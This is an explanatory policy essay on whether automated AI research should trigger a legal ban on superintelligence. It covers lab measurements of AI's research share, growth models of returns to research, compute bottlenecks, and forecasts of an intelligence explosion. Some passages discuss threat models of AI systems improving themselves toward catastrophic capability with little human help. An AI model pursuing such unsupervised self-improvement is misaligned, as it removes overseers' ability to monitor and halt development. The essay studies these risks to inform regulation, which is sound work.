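# Automated AI research as an early trigger for banning superintelligence

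## Superintelligence bans and the idea of an earlier trigger

A superintelligence prohibition is a legal ban on developing AI systems far more capable than humans, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. The best-known call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and saw it as a demand for adequate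 safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction.

The operative sentence leaves "superintelligence" undefined. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the institute's website now dates it to March 2026), defined it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The introduction to the Statement is stricter, requiring that a superintelligence can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If a regulator tested a system on 100 cognitive tasks and it beat the best human at 70 of them, it would count as a superintelligence under the press release's definition but fall well short of the introduction's. Later advocates have leaned towards the stricter reading. In RUSI's 2026 commentary *The Case for Banning Superintelligent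 AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne wrote of AI "vastly more capable than humans across every domain".

A legal test on these lines is a breadth test: a system meets it by outperforming humans on all, or essentially all, cognitive tasks.

### Why a ban needs a trigger

A ban on superintelligence has to bind developers before anyone has built the thing it prohibits, so inspectors can't look for it the way they would look for a banned chemical. The drafter therefore needs a trigger, an observable fact that brings the ban into force. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, made the same point about a voluntary halt in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The Statement's signatories were fairly clear about what should lift their prohibition,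 but they offered only the definition of superintelligence as a trigger.

Researchers at the leading laboratories are debating which fact to use as the trigger. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One difficulty is that pretraining loss is measured before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much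 of their skill at coding and science. A measure that every laboratory can compute will appeal to anyone drafting a ban, but it also has to track the danger.

### Uneven capability

The breadth of an AI system's abilities is a poor measure of its danger if AI improves unevenly, as it has so far. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that machines overtook humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker in 2017. None of those systems could do anything else. Today's language models are far broader, but their abilities are still uneven. By April 2026, Anthropic's best model could speed up a piece of training code many times more than a skilled researcher could in a working day, but people at the company were still clearly better at deciding which problems were worth the effort.

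Ordinary jobs mix the two sorts of demand. A system might write better software than any engineer yet be unable to run a small office for a year, because it forgets commitments it made months earlier or cannot tell a serious complaint from a trivial one. Such a weakness in an otherwise strong system is a capability gap. Since a breadth test covers nearly every task, a modest number of persistent gaps is enough to keep a system from meeting it. The date of the ban therefore depends on the slowest skills to develop, which may have little to do with how dangerous the system is.

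### The research trigger

A research trigger would bring the ban into force earlier. A system meets the trigger when it can do AI research or greatly speed it up, even if it is weak at other tasks. The argument for singling out this skill is that it can produce the others. A system that cannot run an office but can invent training methods might work out why it fails at that job, or build a successor that can do it. The time between being very good at AI research and being better than people at nearly everything could then be shorter than a government needs to notice and respond. Lawmakers would separately have to choose what happens once a system crosses the line, such as requiring a report or halting development outright.

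The underlying idea dates from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many later writers questioned this conclusion.

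Good began with a machine that already surpassed everyone at everything, and deduced that it could design machines. The research trigger depends on something close to the converse, which Good's premise does not establish: a machine that can design machines, and perhaps not much else, will soon surpass everyone at everything.

Hastings-Woodhouse gave a closer modern version of the argument. AI research is one cognitive task among many, but it may be the only one that has to be automated to reach superintelligence. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that trained an automated researcher could run many copies at once. Predicting whether, and how fast, those copies would close the remaining gaps requires a model of how research turns into capability.

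### One cycle of AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems proposing, coding, running and judging the experiments that produce better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It cautions that few studies describe what AI research work consists of, and divides the work roughly by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

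AI research runs in a loop. Someone has an idea, for instance that a model will learn faster if its training data comes in a different order. Someone writes the code, and the team trains two small models, one with each ordering, and compares them. The team then judges whether the difference is real and whether it is likely to hold at a larger scale. The ideas that survive go into a large training run, which produces the next model, and that model helps with the next round of research.

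Anthropic's June 2026 account is the most useful single source on how much of this loop AI had taken over, though the company was describing itself and a Claude model did the grading in two of the measurements. By then, AI did most of the coding and ran most of the well-specified experiments, but people still mostly chose which problems to work on.

The best evidence on whether AI can come up with research ideas is an April 2026 project in which Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of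 computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thought this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

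To measure progress on the experiment step, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-times result is weak evidence of what a model could achieve on real training runs. The comparisons with the earlier model and with the human are more reliable.

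The evidence is thinnest on judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. But these moments were chosen because the researcher had erred. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with this record can help to catch a researcher's mistakes, but would be a poor replacement for a researcher who is working well.

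According to the account, Claude did troubleshooting in the training run itself, while people still set the goals. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days.

AI's share of the research work kept growing after June. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research AI performs. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August, up from nothing in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The same month OpenAI announced an automated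 "research intern" for well-defined work, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

### Uplift, effective compute and experiment compute

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful research a human team does in a given time. A team that finishes in one month what would have taken it four months without AI has an uplift of 4. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate of 4 for their own uplift, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

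An uplift of 4 does not make AI improve four times as fast. Suppose a project spends half its time on human labour and half waiting for experiments to finish. Quadrupling the speed of the labour cuts the total time to 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original, so the project runs only 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast labour would only double its speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The progress multiplier is the relevant measure of AI's pace, and it is how many times faster capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluation group METR put the multiplier at about two for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks.

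Estimates differ on how much uplift is needed for a given increase in progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that making labour about five times as fast would be enough. A drafter who set a threshold in terms of uplift would have to decide which estimate is closer.

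Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations, using algorithms three times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 3 × 10^26 operations by last year's standard. Automated researchers could therefore raise effective compute by improving algorithms, without any new chips.

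Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. A laboratory with 4,000 chips for experiments can run 40 experiments a day if each one occupies 100 chips for a day. If AI raises the number of promising ideas from 40 a day to 4,000, the laboratory can still run only 40 experiments a day unless it makes them smaller, though it can learn more from those 40 by choosing them better. Computing power is also comparatively easy for outsiders to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quoted Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

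### Two objections

Critics can object that nobody can measure the capability well enough to base a law on it. Toner and colleagues found existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and noted that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, in different ways. According to Fortune, some apply it to any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the magazine that older models have for years helped to write the code behind newer ones. Developers therefore crossed the threshold long ago if the definition is loose, but if it is strict they might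 cross it without realising, which Hastings-Woodhouse thought could easily happen.

The other objection is that, even if the automation of AI research can be measured, it may matter less than supposed, because AI might automate most of that research and still not become generally superior for a long time. The workshop's participants split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and those who expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warned that new data may not settle the question, because the two camps make different assumptions about how the research works. One reason for doubt is that bottlenecks could slow progress. Anthropic has already found that human review of code holds up its work now that Claude writes so much of the code. Another reason is that AI research has unusually many tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program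 run faster. Much other work can't be checked this way, and some knowledge comes only with time, like the effects of a drug over decades of use. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from incremental work of the kind Claude already does well, and that research judgement may prove to be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. If Anthropic is wrong, a research trigger could halt useful systems many years before any of them came close to outperforming people across the board.

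## How automated research could close a system's remaining gaps

The argument that an automated researcher would soon outgrow its own weaknesses has five premises:

1. AI systems can do most AI research.
2. A company can run them in many copies, each working faster than a person.
3. The extra work yields better methods for building AI.
4. Better methods produce better AI researchers, which then find better methods still.
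5. The same methods repair weaknesses outside research.

Anyone who accepts the premises up to better methods should expect AI to improve faster for a while. If the feedback premise also holds, progress might keep speeding up by itself. But faster progress in AI software does not necessarily lead to a system that can run an office for a year, so the argument also needs its last premise.

Two groups have done much of the work on this argument. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, starts from a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. It examines whether that system could improve software faster than further improvements become harder to find. The other group wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI passes human ability within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast*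 (2025) supplied the numbers for the scenario's final stretch, and they revised their approach that December in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Both groups model the first four premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland also put a number on the last one, but it has the least support of their estimates.

### From AI coders to a research workforce

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers from August and September 2025. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, from tools that help with programming to agents that run whole research cycles. One, at a leading AI company, thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about the explosive growth that might follow. The sample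 probably leans towards people who already took the question seriously, because the interviewers approached 182 researchers and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and personal connections.

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated are sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a central date of about 2032 and criticizes the AI Futures Model for depending far too heavily on growth in AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In that model, changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Drafters can work with this uncertainty because a trigger tied to a capability takes effect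 whenever the capability arrives.

The premise about copies is easier to defend because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that a leading company would have the equivalent of ten million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. They estimated that it could use 5 per cent of that computing power to run 200,000 copies as automated researchers, which would do the work of 50,000 agents each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. These figures rest on guesses about model size and chip speed, but even if they are ten times too high, the company would have a research workforce far larger than any it could hire.

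### A model of returns to research

Writers on both sides of the debate use a model from the economics of growth to work out what such a workforce would achieve. Let A be software efficiency, so that doubling A means getting the same performance from half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour. The model is then:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate here is proportional, like a percentage per year. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The constant k covers everything else, including the supply of experiment compute, and critics doubt that k would stay constant while labour grew rapidly.

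Suppose first that a company's research labour rises tenfold and then stays there. With λ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If efficiency had been on course to double in six months, it now doubles in 1.9. But ideas are getting harder to find and the workforce has stopped growing, so with β = 0.5 every doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. The next three take 2.7, 3.8 and 5.4 months, which brings the total gain to sixteenfold in about 14 months. The fifth takes 7.6 months, so progress is then slower than the original pace. This one-off jump follows from the first three premises alone.

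The feedback comes in when L grows with A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, and so a simple version of the model sets L proportional to A. Replacing L with A in the equation, and folding the constant of proportion into k, gives:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If the two are equal, the percentage growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows even though the researchers keep improving. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming λ = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

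| β | λ/β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 11.2 months | 84 months |

Much of the published debate is about whether λ/β, often written r, is above or below 1, which matters for whether the process could run away. In the accelerating case, the time per doubling shrinks so steadily that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 90 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point as software approaches its limits.

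For a government with two or three years to respond, the size of the initial jump may matter more. An initial jump of 3.2 times shortens the totals in the table to about 14, 19 and 26 months. A decelerating process that starts with a large jump therefore reaches a thousandfold gain well before an accelerating one that starts without it, so even certainty that r was slightly below 1 would give a regulator little reassurance.

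### How large the jump might be

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the jump by supposing that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of a team's research about 100 times as fast. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineers much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The overall gain is much smaller because the team still has to wait for experiments and interpret them.

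The remaining gain comes from using chips better. A company normally spreads its chips over several teams, since any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If code could be written instantly, the company could put all its chips behind the most valuable project for a time, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Running smaller experiments might multiply that by 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs before they ruin a run by another 1.2 to 2. They also lowered the estimate somewhat because copies of one model share blind spots. Multiplying the factors gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, which they called a guess.

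The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job rather than just the coding. They rejected that figure as too high and relied on surveys instead. One of their calculations starts with researchers working 30 times as fast on an unchanged stock of chips. Each then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they estimated would cut the pace to 22 per cent, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then cut the result roughly in half for lack of diversity, and got 26. The 22 per cent came from extrapolating informal polls, one of them with six respondents, and the 2.5 from a survey of eight friends and acquaintances at leading laboratories. A second survey method gave 24. Both calculations use the same factor of 2.5,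 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Outside forecasters expected less in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study published in August 2025. Eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have strong records on general questions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the AI forecasters and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When told to assume that AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups moved to 20.5 and 18 per cent respectively.

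So even people who granted the first premise, on a fairly demanding test, mostly expected no threefold speed-up by 2029. But their answers depended on how the study described the capability. When the condition was that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the AI forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters stayed much more doubtful. The wording therefore matters to drafters, because beating people at month-long projects and being able to replace them sound similar, yet the AI forecasters drew very different conclusions from them.

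### Whether better researchers keep the process going

In the AI Futures Project's model, the feedback comes mainly from research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, further progress on the same chips depends mainly on getting more from each experiment. In the model's fastest runs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. That happens only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is another form of the condition λ > β. In other runs, the process slows down and further progress requires more computing power.

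Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe another route, in which the learning procedure stays fixed. A model generates training data, learns from it, and so becomes better at generating the next batch. They drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants and called both routes "speculative hypotheses". They also distinguished the automation of most of a company's research from a second threshold, often confused with it, at which AI agents could improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little extra computing power and little human help. They argued that agents might reach the first threshold without ever reaching the second. On their view, a research trigger set at the first would take effect when the second might be close or might never arrive.

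### Published estimates of returns

Nobody has observed a workforce of automated researchers for long enough to measure r directly, so most estimates come from the history of human research. In the growth model, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if the growth of labour just offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, which happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If efficiency doubled every year while research labour doubled every two years, r would be 2.

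Efficiency is easier to measure than labour. Researchers compare how much computing power older and newer algorithms need to reach the same score. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explains why labour is harder to measure. Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities into companies, and counting only company staff leaves out everyone else who contributed. These errors can change the conclusion. In the example above, if research effort had actually doubled every year, r would be 1 and there would be no acceleration. Existing estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give a substantial chance that r is above 1, but their ranges also extend below 1. The post proposes targeted experiments, since more analysis of the same history is unlikely to narrow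 the ranges much.

Individual researchers' best guesses vary just as much. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by early 2025. With λ = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take 31 months at a value of 2 and 47 months at 1.2. Davidson starts from gains in efficiency and then doubles the result, because better algorithms also let a model do things that older algorithms could not do at any realistic scale.

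Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that doubling was too small an adjustment for such new abilities, and arrived at an r of about 4, which would bring ten doublings down to 24 months. They assumed that humans alone would need ten years of research to build an AI equal to a leading company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Going from ten years of accumulated research to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. According to their survey, this makes progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives roughly 4. But the five years was the middle of a range from one year to 25. The same calculation gives an r of 17 for one year and 1.3 for 25, so the figure of 4 depends mostly on their intuition about that gap.

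Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the lowest estimate, in an argument that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe in order to rebut. Erdil and Barnett expect r to be near or below 1 once the estimate accounts for research's dependence on data and on compute for experiments. Even if r starts higher, they expect it to fall below 1 soon. On their view, the whole episode would improve efficiency less than tenfold.

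Researchers also disagree about how far software can improve. A model from the research group Epoch AI caps total gains at 10,000 times today's efficiency by default, which leaves room for about 13 doublings. Davidson's default cap is a trillion times, or about 40 doublings. With the lower cap, accelerating progress would reach the limit soon after it became noticeably fast.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ, and the historical method estimates only the ratio r. These estimates show that self-sustaining acceleration is plausible, but they are too imprecise for lawmakers to assume it in a statute. A legal trigger justified only if r exceeded 1 would depend on a number that specialists place anywhere from below 1 to 4.

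### From better software to broader ability

The growth model ends with a large value of A, which measures efficiency. A company that doubles A can train the same model with half the chips, but the model will have the same weaknesses. To broaden the model's skills, the company has to use the chips it saved. It can train a model with more effective compute and hope that the weak skills improve along with the strong ones, or it can have its automated researchers work on particular capability gaps. The equation has no term for how well either approach would work.

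Kokotajlo and Lifland worked through one gap in detail, between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, and their cases are a useful guide to the others. They gave a 15 per cent chance that there would be no gap, because the missing skills would develop along with coding ability. They gave a 25 per cent chance that developers would need only new training exercises, such as asking the model to predict an experiment's result before running it, and estimated that this would take humans alone two years. In another 30 per cent of cases, the exercises would also need so much computing power that developers would have to find better algorithms. In the last 30 per cent, the problem was scientific, for instance because current methods need too many examples or a clear signal of success. They estimated that either of the last two cases would take about five years of human work.

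If a system forgets commitments in an office, the fault could fall under any of these headings. Training on a year of simulated office life might fix it, or the system might need a kind of memory that nobody has invented yet. Automated researchers would help in both cases, but outsiders could not tell in advance which fix was needed.

For each step of the full path, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI help, then shortened those times using a progress multiplier. Their multiplier compares software progress with and without AI assistance, whereas others compare the present with an earlier period. The ranges are 80 per cent intervals, and the times assume no growth in training compute.

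| Starting point | Multiplier at the start | Next milestone | Work by humans alone | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or none | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

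For the last premise, in the final row, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that spreading superhuman ability from AI research to every other cognitive task would take about half as much progress as going from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher. They expected this because many research skills "will transfer to other domains", especially if the training aims at general ability, but they cited no measurements. The weakness remains in the December 2025 revision, where the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

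This premise is in some tension with the first one on the list. Erdil and Barnett argued that AI research draws on such a broad set of abilities that AI may automate it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed about the breadth and saw it as a reason to expect research skills to transfer, but they expected companies to automate research early anyway because they have the incentive and the data. The more varied the skills that research requires, the more plausible it is that an automated researcher will soon be good at everything, but the less extra warning a research trigger gives compared with a breadth test. If research needs only a narrow set of skills, the trigger fires early, but there is less reason to expect general superiority to follow.

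A wrong guess about the amount of extra progress would change the forecast surprisingly little. Suppose that extending the system's abilities to other tasks took three times as much progress as the step to a superintelligent researcher, instead of half as much. With their central values, Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula then gives about 670 years of work for humans alone. At 250 times human speed, the same work would still take less than three years.

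The forecast is much more sensitive to whether the multiplier applies to this work at all. The multiplier describes progress on software, where an automated researcher can try an idea and see the result in hours or days. If testing whether a system can run an office for a year requires letting it run one for that long, a faster researcher still has to wait a year for the result.

Lifland later estimated a slower transition than the original forecast, which had a median of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, Lifland's settings gave a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and 43 per cent within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent to account for factors the model omits, chiefly the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. On those odds, a ban triggered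 by a breadth test would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of coming into force within a year of full automation of coding, and a 40 per cent chance of still not being in force after three years.

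## Whether faster research shortens the time to general superiority

Forecasts of a short transition assume that a company can keep making more progress by adding researchers, and that progress in AI research spreads to other abilities. Critics have disputed both assumptions, and at least one has also doubted that an AI would build its own successor. Leading laboratories have given conflicting accounts of whether AI has sped up their work.

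### Labour and experiment compute

The most common objection is that a larger workforce would not have enough chips to test its ideas. The growth model includes the compute for these experiments only as part of its constant, k. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held with AI researchers, more than twice as often as data.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how easily labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or finding cheaper ones. If σ is below 1, labour soon stops helping unless the company also gets more chips. The standard formula is:

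research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and the company then adds automated researchers but no chips.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 35 | 1.98 |
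| 1,000 | 330 | 2.00 |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double, the same limit that Amdahl's law sets for a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. In the growth model with λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour would make software improve about six times as fast in the first case and 1.4 times as fast in the second.

Whether progress can keep accelerating also depends on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and progress keeps accelerating if λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They think it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without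 any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies that respond to this by buying far more computing power per employee are treating the two as substitutes. On this measure σ was 2.58. But a realistic test of a new idea gets more expensive as the largest models grow, so they also ran a version that counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

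Both estimates are weak. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts experiments, this is close to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The more optimistic version uses raw computing power. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

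A better reply to the pessimistic estimate is that AI might learn more from small experiments. If a company can predict how a method will perform from a test a thousandth of the size of its largest training run, it can run a thousand such tests with the computing power of that one run. Whitfill and Wu hold the relative size of tests fixed, but automated researchers with better judgement could learn enough from smaller ones. The gain would be limited, because some methods look unpromising until someone tries them at scale. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two examples: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each input. A company that tested only small models might have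 rejected both.

Another possible bottleneck is the work that only people can do. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks, and the workforce of automated researchers stops growing.

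Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, because each doubling of AI's time horizon seems to automate about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs.

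Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability because the data are too noisy to support one. In the simulations, the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

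Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, combines the compute objection with one about data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil said a software-only explosion would require something like ten years of progress in six months. Better AI would have to keep extracting that progress, through many orders of magnitude, from a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thought the evidence too thin to give this more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

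Kokotajlo expects many of the limitations of current systems to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. This is more convincing for data than for chips. Models need far more examples than people do, and a better algorithm might fix that, but it wouldn't add chips to a data centre. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most cognitive work, was another three decades away, but Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. Even a lawmaker who accepted Erdil's odds over Kokotajlo's would face a chance of at least one in ten within three years.

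### Which gaps faster research can close

Even if AI research became 20 times as fast, the remaining capability gaps would not all close 20 times as fast, because the speedup for each gap depends on what is missing.

Automated researchers would help most where progress depends on finding a better training method. If a system forgets its commitments because nobody has found a good way to give it long-term memory, thousands of automated researchers could try thousands of designs and test each on simulated office work within hours. The time needed to close such a gap could shrink almost in proportion to the speedup in research.

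Other gaps can be closed with existing methods, by training a larger model or training for longer. The company can buy more chips, which means waiting for data centres to be built, or it can wait for better algorithms that do more with its existing chips. At Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years. If research ran three times as fast, it would take ten months. Faster research therefore helps here too, but only as fast as it improves efficiency, and Tadepalli found that rate to be the most uncertain number in the calculation.

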